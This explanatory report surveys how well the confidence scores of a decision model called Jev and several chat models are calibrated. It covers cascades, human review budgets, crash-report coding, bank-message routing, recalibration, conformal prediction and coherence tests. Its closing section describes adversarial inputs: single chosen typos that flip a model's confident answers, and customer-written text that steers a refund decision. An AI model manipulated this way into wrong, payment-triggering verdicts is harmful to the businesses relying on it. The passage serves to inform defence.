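The chat models failed on empathy too, with ECEs between about 0.48 and 0.64, and none scored above 31.4 in macro-F1. RoBERTa-large had reached 71.6 after training on labeled examples, so the texts contain enough information to predict the labels. The likely problem is that the instructions don't convey where the annotators drew the line between levels. A company's categories could cause the same problem if, for example, its staff follow an unwritten rule about which complaints count as urgent.

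Labels like these are also open to dispute, so some confident "errors" may be reasonable answers. Five annotators separately scored each item in the politeness task, so Ibrahim and Zaki could test whether models were less confident when people disagreed. None of the six models they examined showed this pattern. Disputed labels matter less for extracting an invoice total, which usually has one right answer, than for judging tone or urgency.

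Jev may be better calibrated on business records, since TypeSafe built it for decisions in software, but this study can't show that. It can be hard to predict where a model's confidence will be unreliable. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's calibration to be unusually bad on Indian English, but its ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison. They recommend checking a small set of labeled examples for each new kind of question before trusting any threshold.

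### Passing doubtful items to a chat model

Jev's low price and good ranking make it a natural first stage in a cascade, which keeps Jev's confident answers and sends the rest to a stronger model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the stronger model and a threshold of 0.8, the cascade had a median accuracy of 0.674, compared with 0.678 for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much.

The saving depends on the partner's price. Every item goes through Jev, and a share $e$ of them also goes to the partner. If $c_J$ and $c_P$ are the two prices per item, the cost relative to using the partner alone is

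$$\frac{c_J}{c_P} + e.$$

Jev costs roughly 5% as much as Gemini on the median task, and about 51% of the items went on to Gemini, so the combined cost is about $0.05 + 0.51 = 0.56$ times the cost of using Gemini alone. If either price doubled or halved, this figure would stay between 0.54 and 0.61.

When the chat model is cheap, the cost of running Jev takes up most of the saving. Jev costs about 60% as much as Gemma 4 31B. A cascade of the two cost 84% as much as Gemma alone at a threshold of 0.5, and 113% as much at 0.8. The paper's summary that cascades cost a quarter to half as much as the chat model therefore doesn't hold for Gemma.

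The Gemma cascade raised accuracy from 0.626 to 0.638 at the lower threshold, and a cascade with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it from 0.622 to 0.639 at 27% of Haiku's cost. A cascade can beat its stronger member when the two models make different mistakes. On the Indian English task, for example, only Jev was right on 106 of the 266 items, and only the best chat model was right on 40. The gains are small, and Ibrahim and Zaki tried six thresholds, including the ones reported here, so a company that fixed its threshold beforehand might do slightly worse.

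Tang and Zheng argue that such a system should be compared with a cascade that starts with a cheap chat model. Ibrahim and Zaki tested only cascades that start with Jev. Gemma would be an obvious alternative to Jev as the first stage before Gemini, but its confidence would need correcting first. On the median task, it gave 82% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or above, and only 66% of those answers were right.

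Doubtful items can also go to human reviewers. At a threshold of 0.9, they would read about 62% of the items, which would cost $31 per 1,000 items at $0.05 per check and $625 at $1 per check. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, median accuracy would be 94.4%, because the remaining errors are in answers that nobody would check.

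## How many answers people must check: Texas crash reports and bank messages

Human checking can cost far more than running the model, so a company needs a rule for deciding which answers to check. Suppose a clerk's check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $40. If an answer is right with probability $p$, acting on it unchecked costs an average of $40(1-p)$ dollars in errors. Automation is cheaper when

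$$40(1-p) < 2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{2}{40} = 0.95.$$

This is a simple case of decision theory, which combines probabilities with costs to choose an action, as *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) explains. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If answers marked 0.95 are right only 88% of the time, errors cost an average of 0.12 × $40 = $4.80 per answer, so the $2 check would have been cheaper.

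The rule also holds only if the clerk catches every error. A clerk who catches only 80% of them prevents less damage for the same $2, so the threshold falls to $1 - 2/(0.8 \times 40) \approx 0.94$. If an error costs $400 instead of $40, the threshold for a perfect clerk rises to 0.995. A company whose errors all cost about the same can find one good threshold by trial, even with inaccurate probabilities. If the cost depends on the size of each invoice, the threshold changes from case to case, and the probabilities have to be accurate over a wide range.

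### Coding 195,857 crash reports

A Texas police crash report has a form with set fields and a short narrative by the officer. The narrative often mentions things the form leaves out, such as a driver who fell asleep. Rafe and Das used Jev to turn 195,857 of these narratives into data. Jev answered 27 questions about each one, 16 of them yes/no questions such as whether a driver had been drinking or a tire had failed.

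This cost $0.154 per thousand narratives, or about $30 in all. At that rate, the full collection of 5 million narratives would cost $774. Most of the cost came from the questions, which took up about 3,450 tokens per request, compared with 89 for a typical narrative.

To measure accuracy, three people with graduate training in transportation safety answered a selection of the yes/no questions for each of 400 narratives. They used the same written criteria as Jev and did not see its answers. Rafe and Das dropped 49 disputed or unclear cases, which left 2,416 human judgments. They had deliberately included many cases where Jev was unsure, so they weighted the results to represent ordinary narratives. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions and stated a probability for each.

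| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | ECE | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |

Fable was clearly more accurate than Jev, but the gap between Jev and Sol could be due to chance. Sol had the lowest F1 but by far the best calibration. In another test, however, its stated confidence was much too high. The chat models could reason before answering, so they used more computation than Jev. The study did not measure their cost, but it estimates from list prices that a mid-priced chat model would cost about 52 times as much as Jev.

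All three expected calibration errors are much lower than Jev's median of 0.157 on the social-science labeling tasks, mainly because "yes" was the right answer in only 2.7% of cases and most of the "no" answers were obvious.

### What a slope of 1.63 means

The calibration slope comes from fitting a curve that predicts how often "yes" is right from the probability the model gave it. The curve uses log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1:

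$$\text{logit}(q) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability, $q$ is the predicted frequency of "yes", $a$ is the intercept and $b$ is the slope. Perfect calibration means $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are not extreme enough, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For Jev, the slope was 1.63 and the intercept was -0.82, which gives these values:

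| Jev's probability of "yes" | Frequency of "yes" on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |

Jev was therefore too cautious at both ends of the scale. A company with a threshold of 0.95 would send a clerk some answers that were reliable enough to automate. Between 0.5 and 0.79, however, Jev's "yes" answers were right less often than its scores indicated.

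The probabilities were also too high, averaging 4.8% when the true share was 2.7%. This difference of 2.1 percentage points accounts for nearly all of Jev's ECE. An agency that added up the probabilities to estimate the number of drunk-driving or phone-related crashes would overcount by about 80% on average across the questions, but the error would not affect an agency that used them only to rank narratives for review.

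### Why two decimals fail for rare events

Jev reports its probabilities to two decimals. In 2.4 million answers to yes/no questions, it returned 1 only twice and never returned 0. Its lowest value was therefore 0.01, which is too high for events that occur in fewer than one case in a hundred.

One question asked whether anyone involved in the crash was pregnant. In a random sample of 150,000 narratives, Jev put the probability above 0.5 for about 170, but its probabilities added up to about 1,770. About 80% of that total came from narratives that Jev gave a probability of 0.01, nearly all of which had nothing to do with pregnancy.

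Better judgment by the model could not fix this. If the lowest possible probability is $\delta$ and the event's true frequency is a smaller number $\rho$, the average probability must be at least $\delta$. The average gap between probability and frequency can't be smaller than the gap between their averages, so

$$\text{ECE} \ge \delta - \rho.$$

Police forms record phone use in 0.43% of crashes. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) on the phone-use question, measured against those forms, can't be below 0.0057, even if Jev ranks every narrative perfectly.

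Recalibration can replace 0.01 with a smaller number, such as the fitted curve's 0.0002, but it can't separate a one-in-a-hundred case from a one-in-a-million case if both came back as 0.01. The top of the scale has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.995, as for the $400 error, almost every "yes" from Jev would go to a clerk.

### Counting the records to review

A company might ask how many answers people must check to keep the error rate below 5%. That number is not useful for rare events. If 1% of narratives mention a medical emergency, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and meets the target with no human review, but it misses every emergency. Rafe and Das compared the answers to nine of the questions with the fields on the police form, and all nine met the 5% target with no human review.

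They therefore define the review budget over flagged records, the ones where Jev's probability of "yes" is above 0.5. Suppose Jev flags 1,000 narratives, and the 700 with the highest probabilities are right 90% of the time. If 90% is good enough, the agency can accept those 700 and have a person read the other 300, for a review budget of 30%. In general, let $c(t)$ be the share of flagged records with a probability of at least $t$, and let $\pi(t)$ be the share of those that are right. The budget for a target of 90% is

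$$H = 1 - \max\{c(t) : \pi(t) \ge 0.90\}.$$

If no threshold reaches the target, people must read every flagged record. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same labels would understate how much people must check, so the study used half of the narratives to choose it and the other half to test it.

Across all the questions, the review budget was only 0.8% of flagged records, because questions that Jev answered well produced most of the flags. Hit-and-run crashes accounted for about 35% of the flags, and Jev was right on 99% of those. The budget varied widely between questions. Six of the 16 needed no review, but people would have to read 72% of the flags for driving the wrong way, 68% for intentional crashes and 64% for unworn seat belts. The last two figures are rough because the labeled sample contained only five true cases of each.

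Even checking 72% of the answers can take little time. Texas produces about 558,000 usable narratives a year, and Jev would flag nearly 8,000 of them for wrong-way driving. Reading 72% of those at the labelers' median pace of 7.4 seconds per narrative would take about 12 hours.

Data can be incomplete even when the budget is low. Jev's flags for vehicle defects were 96% right, so the budget for that question was zero, but Jev found only 54% of the narratives that mentioned a defect. It would miss roughly 10,000 a year, and reviewers would not see them because they read only flagged records. An agency also has to check a sample of unflagged records to find these misses.

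The number of answers people must check also depends on what counts as the right answer. When Rafe and Das used the police form instead of the human labels, eight of the nine questions required people to read essentially every flagged record. Officers often describe something in the narrative without recording it on the form, so many correct flags looked like false alarms. Where Jev flagged something that the form did not record, the human labelers agreed with Jev 59% of the time. A company that tests a model against its own old records could overestimate how much checking it needs in the same way.

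Leaving out the 49 disputed cases had the opposite effect. If Jev was wrong on all of them, the overall budget rises from 0.8% to 6.9%.

### Routing bank messages

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) describes a test by the company Verne in which Jev was overconfident. Jev sorted messages from Banking77, a public collection of customer questions, into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%.

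The gap varied with Jev's confidence. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same overall result on 3,076 messages from the same collection, with an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.087, compared with Verne's 0.086.

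Islam advises companies to set the threshold using accuracy on their own labeled messages rather than Jev's figures. With a target of 95% accuracy, about 58% to 60% of the messages could skip human review. This target is less strict than the cost rule's threshold of 0.95, based on the $2 check and the $40 error, because it requires automated answers to be right 95% of the time on average, while the cost rule requires each one to have at least a 95% chance of being right.

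The answers for the 41% of messages at confidence 1.0 were right more often than the target requires, so automation can include some less accurate answers and still meet the target. If 59% of messages are automated and exactly 95% of them are right, the additional 18% are right only about 89% of the time. Automating one of these additional messages costs more than $4 in expected errors, while checking it costs $2. The table applies these costs to 1,000 messages, assuming that a clerk catches every error.

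| Policy | Messages checked | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Automate only confidence 1.0 | 590 | about 10 | $1,590 |
| Automate 59%, with 95% right on average | 410 | about 30 | $2,000 |
| Automate everything | 0 | about 205 | $8,200 |

Automating up to the 95% target saves nothing compared with checking everything. With an average error rate of 5%, errors cost an average of 0.05 × $40 = $2 per automated message, the same as a check. Automating fewer messages is cheaper because people then check the ones whose expected error cost is more than $2.

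In 6.2% of the messages, or about 76, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero. Because there are 77 options and the probabilities have only two decimals, these zeros may often be very small probabilities rounded down. A threshold can still send these messages to a person, who can choose the right category regardless of Jev's probabilities, although Islam concludes that neither a threshold nor falling back on Jev's second choice can recover these cases. Only about 13 of the answers at confidence 1.0 were wrong, so at least 63 of the 76 messages had a lower confidence, and a strict threshold would have sent them to a person.

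### Three ways to correct the probabilities

The three common methods of recalibration differ in how many kinds of error they can correct and how many labels they need.

Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, $T$. It normally divides the model's scores by $T$. When a model returns only probabilities, the company can instead raise each one to the power $1/T$ and divide the results by their total so they add up to 1. Suppose Jev gives three categories probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. With $T = 2$, the method takes their square roots, 0.81, 0.50 and 0.32, and rescales them to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19.

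In Verne's test, fitting $T$ on 50 labeled messages reduced the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.058, because $T$ is a single number and takes few labels to estimate. The method can't lower the confidence of an answer that has a probability of 1, because every other category has a probability of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

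Fifty labels may be enough to estimate $T$, but they are too few to prove that a threshold is safe. In Verne's data, only about 20 of the 50 would have a confidence of 1.0. If the true accuracy of such answers were 95%, all 20 would still be right 36% of the time. The company would need 59 right answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

Platt scaling adjusts two numbers, the intercept and slope of the log-odds curve used for the crash reports. On yes/no questions, temperature scaling uses the same curve with an intercept of zero, so it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling would not have worked for the crash reports, where a probability of 0.5 should have been about 0.31. Platt scaling can shift all the probabilities down and make them more extreme at the same time.

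Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises. Suppose four equally large groups, in order of rising confidence, were right 44%, 60%, 55% and 90% of the time. The drop from 60% to 55% breaks the rule, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both 57.5%. The steps can correct errors of almost any shape, but with few labels they may fit random variation.

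For the crash reports, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reduced the ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069 on narratives that Rafe and Das had not used to fit them. Rafe and Das could fit a separate Platt curve for only 11 of the 16 questions, because the other five had fewer than 20 "yes" labels. The separate curves improved ten of the 11. The exception was vehicle defects, where Jev's main problem was missed cases. Labeling took each person about 3.4 hours, so for rare events, finding enough positive cases can be harder than paying for the labels.

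Another option is to leave the probabilities alone and move the cutoff between "yes" and "no". This can make up for probabilities that are generally too high or too low, but it can't fix a poor ranking of the cases. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labeled examples to choose a cutoff for each of eight kinds of unfair clauses in online terms of service. This raised the F1 score pooled across all eight kinds from 0.50 to 0.75. The same approach did not help with the crash reports, where no question with a stable cutoff gained as much as 0.05.

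### A guarantee from conformal prediction

Recalibration improves the probabilities but does not guarantee an error rate. Conformal prediction can guarantee one, under certain conditions, by returning a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rombach and Mehdiyev, 2026) applies it to reading receipts. The paper's model, LayoutLMv2, assigns each word on a receipt a label such as "date", "total" or "tip", and gives every possible label a score.

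The method first looks at words whose correct labels are known. Suppose that for 98 of 100 such words, the correct label scored at least 3.1. For each new word, the software then keeps every label with a score of at least 3.1. If only "total" qualifies, the company can process the word automatically. If "total" and "subtotal" both qualify, it goes to a clerk. When the new words come from the same source as the checked ones,

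$$P(\text{the correct label is in the set}) \ge 0.98,$$

apart from a small correction for the limited number of checked words. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. An overconfident model can have it too, because the threshold comes from the scores that correct labels actually received.

Rombach and Mehdiyev set the threshold with 4,074 words from 100 receipts and tested it on 472 others. They also used the 100 receipts to choose the best version of the model, which weakens the guarantee slightly. The sets still contained the correct label about 98% of the time. For 70% of the words, the set had only one label, and that label was right 98.3% of the time.

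Stricter guarantees left little to automate. At 99%, only 8.4% of the words had a single label. At 99.5%, none did, and the average set contained 12 labels.

The guarantee is an average over all words, so it may not hold for a particular field. The sets contained the correct label 99.5% of the time for the prices of individual products but only 93.1% of the time for tips. A company could set a separate threshold for each label, but rare labels like tips may have too few examples for this.

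In 41% of the receipts, at least one word's set of labels left out the correct one. Receipts average about 40 words, so a 2% miss rate would affect about 55% of them if misses were independent. The misses therefore probably cluster on receipts that are hard to read.

With Jev's rounded probabilities as the scores, this method could not give a useful guarantee above about 94%. In Verne's test, Jev gave the correct category a probability of zero in 6.2% of the messages. To include the correct category at least 95% of the time, the software would have to accept categories with a probability of zero, so every set would contain all 77.

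The condition on new cases, called exchangeability, is that they could trade places with the checked cases without changing the statistics. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the new ones no longer meet this condition and the 98% guarantee no longer applies, even though the software keeps returning sets as before. Rombach and Mehdiyev suggest resetting the threshold regularly with recent documents, or using a version of the method that adjusts the threshold as errors appear. Either way, people have to keep checking some of the automated cases, or the company won't learn about the errors.

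### Why Jev erred in opposite directions

Jev was mostly too cautious on the crash reports and too confident on the bank messages. Both studies used version 1.13, so an update to the model can't explain the difference. The type of question is a more likely cause. Jev answered yes/no questions about the crash reports but had to choose among 77 categories for each bank message.

Deußer and colleagues found a similar split across 37 datasets. When Jev chose among options, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, its probabilities were slightly too low, averaging 46.5% for "yes" when the true share was 51.8%. When asked about many rare labels at once, it gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, though only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev's probabilities were also too high on the crash questions, which were mostly about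 rare events.

Jev answers each question separately and has no information about how common "yes" is in a company's records, which may explain why its yes/no probabilities stay too close to 50%. Two open models that Deußer and colleagues tested also gave rare labels too much probability, so the problem is not specific to Jev.

Choosing among many options doesn't always make Jev overconfident. On CLINC150, another collection of customer requests, Jev had 151 options, was right 89.5% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.025. The categories in Banking77 are narrower and partly overlap, so two may fit the same message even though only one counts as correct. Across the 22 datasets, Jev's calibration was generally worst where its accuracy was lowest. The task in the crash study was clearer because each question came with detailed criteria and the researchers left out cases on which the human labelers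 disagreed.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points to a more general cause. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, and Jev gives the same probability for the same input whichever company sends it. Suppose half of one company's email is spam, and 70% of the messages that Jev marks 0.7 really are spam. At another company, only 10% of email is spam, but the individual spam and ordinary messages look the same as at the first. The odds of spam are then nine times lower, so the same 0.7 corresponds to

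$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.26 \quad \text{in odds, or a probability of about } 0.21.$$

Jev can't be calibrated for both companies unless the request includes information about how common spam is. Molas therefore recommends that a company use Jev's probabilities only to rank cases until it has measured their calibration on its own data, and says a few hundred labeled examples can be enough for Platt scaling. If the share of spam changed, the company would need new labels to update the correction, since a curve fitted at 50% spam would be wrong at 10%.

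## Whether the probabilities stay consistent when the question changes

Recalibration needs labeled examples, but a company can test a model's probabilities without them by asking about the same case in several ways. Suppose an insurer asks a decision model whether the documents support a claim and gets a probability of 0.7, then asks whether the documents do not support the claim and gets 0.6. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3.

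Probabilities for linked questions are coherent if they fit together as the rules of probability require. The usual argument for coherence, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. Someone who buys bets on both "the claim is supported" and "the claim is unsupported" at the model's prices spends $1.30 and gets back $1.00, whichever is true. The same inconsistency affects the insurer's decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, its software pays the claim if the developer asked whether it is supported and rejects it if the developer asked whether it is unsupported.

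### Calibrated answers that contradict each other

A model can be well calibrated on both forms of a question and still give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose the documents support 50 of 100 claims. The model always answers 0.5 when asked whether a claim is supported. When asked whether a claim is unsupported, it answers 0.9 for 50 claims, of which 45 are unsupported, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 are unsupported. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.4 for half of the claims and 0.6 for the rest. Their average sum is exactly 1, so finding the contradiction requires comparing the two answers for each claim.

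Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. A model that gives each of three possible labels a probability of one third, whatever the input, is coherent, but its probabilities are useless for choosing a label.

### Ten linked questions

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev's coherence on 160 items. In 100 of them, the model had to judge whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to judge whether passages from medical research support a yes or a no answer to a question, or leave it open. Each item had three possible labels, and exactly one applied.

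For each label $k$, the team asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. Let $s_k$, $n_k$ and $d_k$ be the probabilities of "yes" to these questions. A tenth question asked the model to choose among the three labels, which gives a probability $c_k$ for each. If all ten answers are coherent, then

$$s_k + n_k = 1, \qquad s_k + d_k = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad n_k = d_k, \qquad s_k = c_k.$$

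These coherence checks do not require knowing the right answer, which is useful when people disagree about it. For one pair of statements about screening for substance abuse, 60 of 100 annotators chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment". Measuring accuracy requires counting one of those labels as right.

The team asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open chat model, the same questions and read its token probabilities for the answers. The table shows how far each model was from satisfying the equations, averaged over the items.

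| What should hold | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A label and its negation add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| A label and "one of the other two" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Not this label" and "one of the other two" match | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| The yes/no and choice questions match | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The team also had Qwen write out a probability for each label and for its negation. The sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.122 on average, about twice as much as Jev's. The difference exceeded 0.1 in only 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but Qwen's errors in those pairs were much larger.

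With a cutoff of 0.5, Jev accepted both a statement and its negation in 31 of 480 pairs and rejected both in one. Qwen's token probabilities were below the cutoff for both in 196 pairs. They averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", although the two should sum to 1.

Jev's errors mostly come from giving individual labels too much probability. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so their probabilities should average one third, but Jev's yes/no probabilities averaged 0.380 and added up to 1.14. A company that asks a separate yes/no question about each category and adds up the results would therefore overcount. Asking one choice question avoids this because Jev's choice probabilities always add up to 1. Dividing the yes/no probabilities by their total also makes them add up to 1, but they still differed from the choice probabilities by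 0.096 on average.

The two formats also differ at the highest probabilities. Jev almost never gives a yes/no answer a probability of 0 or 1, but in another study, where it chose among five options, it gave one option a probability of 1.00 about three quarters of the time. With a threshold of 0.995, a business would automate most of the five-option choices and almost none of the yes/no answers. TypeSafe tells developers not to reuse a threshold from one format in another, and says that the probabilities from separately asked questions may not be consistent with each other.

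### Repeat noise and other explanations

Jev gives slightly different answers when it receives the same request twice, so even a model that is coherent on average would miss the equations a little. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question again a few minutes later. Let $s$ and $n$ be the first answers for a label and its negation, and $s'$ and $n'$ the second. The noise floor is the average of

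$$\frac{|(s - s') + (n - n')|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The difference between two noisy sums varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as one sum, so dividing that difference by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the error that noise alone would cause in a single run. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's actual error of 0.064. Averaging the two runs would have lowered that error by about 30% if it were pure noise, but it lowered it only to 0.063.

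The noise floor has to be measured separately for each model. In the 2026 paper *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, several decision models answered the same 1,273 questions three times. Clef returned exactly the same probability all three times on every question, Liquid d1 did so on 63% of them, and Solar Decide did so on 0.2%. Some of that difference may come from rounding, because probabilities given to more decimal places rarely match exactly.

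A confident model can also look more coherent than it is, because answers near 0 and 1 leave little room for error. But confidence does not explain the gap between Jev and Qwen. When Li and colleagues compared only the 253 pairs where the two models gave a label similar probabilities, the average errors were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Jev's errors were still larger when it was less confident, averaging 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The phrasing of a question therefore matters most to a company whose cutoff is near the middle of the scale.

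Part of the apparent failure of logic may be a general sensitivity to wording. With three labels, "not this label" and "one of the other two" mean the same thing, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060, about as much as its error on negation. In an earlier audit that Li and colleagues cite, negating a question changed Jev's answers no more than rewording it did.

Asking several questions in one request made no difference. When Jev received all ten together, its answers changed by an average of 0.0116, compared with 0.0118 when the team repeated a request. This fits Hume's reconstruction in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (2026). Hume sent Jev about 10,000 requests and concluded that it processes each question in a separate branch with no access to the others. Separate branches keep one answer from distorting another, but they also leave Jev with no way to make its answers consistent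 with each other.

Jev was more coherent than Qwen, but Qwen is only one open chat model and had its reasoning turned off, so the comparison does not show that decision models are more coherent than chat models in general. Qwen's probabilities for a label and its negation added up to less than 1 when taken from its tokens and more than 1 when it stated them, so the result also depends on how researchers extract the probabilities. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

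A company can afford to run this kind of test on its own questions. All 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents.

### The names, order and number of options

*Bongard* (2026), which introduces a rival decision model, reports that Jev gave "heads" a probability of 0.80 on a fair coin. Since the coin favors neither side, the preference has to come from the options' names, their order or what the model learned about them in training. Across 18 questions about coins, dice, cards and similar choices, Jev's average divergence from even odds was 0.769, where zero means perfectly even, and Bongard's was 0.0009. Chat models also favored particular options. Four of the eight tested answered "heads" 40 times out of 40, and seven chose 7 on a ten-sided die at least 95% of the time.

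Such a preference looks like confidence but can't improve accuracy. If a model gives one face of an ordinary die a probability of 0.83, it will still be right only about 17% of the time. The title of *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) gives similar figures of 83% confidence and 19% accuracy for Jev. This is a risk for a company when a support ticket contains too little information to identify the right team, because the model may still strongly favor one.

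A decision model can also follow an option's name instead of the rule attached to it, according to Li and colleagues' account of *Type-safe is not error-free* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If a company names an option "urgent" but defines it as any message about a failed payout, the model might choose it for an angry message about something else. Neutral names such as "category 1" would remove the misleading cue, but they might also remove a helpful one.

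A developer can check whether order matters by asking the same question with the options rearranged. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) uses this check on 200 reports, with the options in their original order, reversed, and in a fixed random order. Li and colleagues instead used all six possible orders of their three labels, so that a preference for one position doesn't always favor the same label.

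The number of options affects Jev's separate confidence value. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives the formula. If there are $K$ options and the most probable one has a probability of $p$, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{Kp - 1}{K - 1}.$$

An answer with a probability of 0.90 has a confidence of 0.80 when there are two options and 0.875 when there are five. A company that requires a confidence of 0.85 would therefore send the two-option answer to a clerk and automate the five-option one, although both have the same probability. The company can avoid this by setting the threshold on the probability instead.

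### *Confidence Is Not a Promise*

Brom compared Jev with five versions of Laya, an open decision model, on 2,000 short requests to a digital assistant, in Portuguese and English. Each model had to choose what the user wanted from five options, the correct one and four others drawn at random. On the half of the items used for reporting, Jev was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 in both languages.

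Jev's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points in each language when Brom drew the wrong options mainly from the same topic as the correct one. Two versions of Laya that Brom had trained on similar requests answered 44% and 37% of these harder items correctly when the request was blank, compared with 20% by chance. They had learned which kinds of request are common, so part of their score did not depend on the text.

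TypeSafe writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". In Brom's test, 724 of the 728 Portuguese answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00 were right, as were 776 of 780 in English. This is good calibration allowing for rounding, because 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up. But no probability threshold could catch the eight wrong answers.

Brom then tested what happens when a company promises that at least 95% or 99% of its automated answers will be right. The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold at which the automated answers in a labeled sample meet the target. The true accuracy is then very close to the target and may fall on either side of it by chance. Brom simulated thousands of labeled samples for each of 190 combinations of model, data and target. For 147 of these combinations, the method missed the target clearly more often than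 the permitted 5% of the time.

The guarantee held in all 190 cases under a stricter method called Learn then Test. It starts at the highest threshold the sample is large enough to test and works down, stopping when the labels no longer give strong evidence that accuracy meets the target. The method requires much more human checking. For a 99% target in Portuguese, Jev could handle 338 of every 1,000 requests automatically, compared with 848 under the simple method, which missed the target in 39% of the samples.

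Like the guarantee from conformal prediction, the one from Learn then Test fails when new requests differ from the labeled sample. With Learn then Test, one trained version of Laya missed a 99% target in 30% of the samples on new items from the same collection.

Changing the language caused more failures. Brom set Jev's threshold in English for a 95% target and applied it to the same requests in 51 other language versions. Jev met the target in only eight, although its ECE never rose above 0.030. In English, Jev was accurate enough to meet the target with almost every answer automated, so the threshold was very low. In languages where Jev's accuracy was more than about one point lower, that threshold let through too many errors. Jev's probabilities had largely adjusted to the harder languages, but the threshold was so low that almost every answer was still accepted.

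Brom added typos and other noise to the requests, which lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. The 95% guarantee failed in 9 of the 12 conditions with typos or mixed noise.

### Who can influence the answer

Random typos affect few answers, but typos chosen for their effect can change many. Brom searched for the single typo that most lowered the probability of Laya's original answer. In Portuguese, one typo changed 27.5% of answers from a version of Laya trained on such requests, and three typos changed 77.5%. In one English example, misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the answer from a weather query, at a probability of 0.9993, to playing music. The median original probability of all the answers that changed was 0.9999. Brom did not run this search on Jev, so Jev's resistance to chosen typos is unknown.

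A model's high confidence offers little protection against inputs chosen for their effect on it, because a model that is calibrated on ordinary inputs may not be calibrated on these.

Text in the input can influence a decision model's verdict, and customers, suppliers and strangers write much of the text that a business's software processes. Limiting the model to a fixed set of options doesn't prevent this. If the options are "refund" and "no refund", a customer's message can't add a third, but it can affect which of the two the model returns. When an option would trigger a payment, the company therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the sender's text, such as searching its own records for the original payment and any earlier refund.
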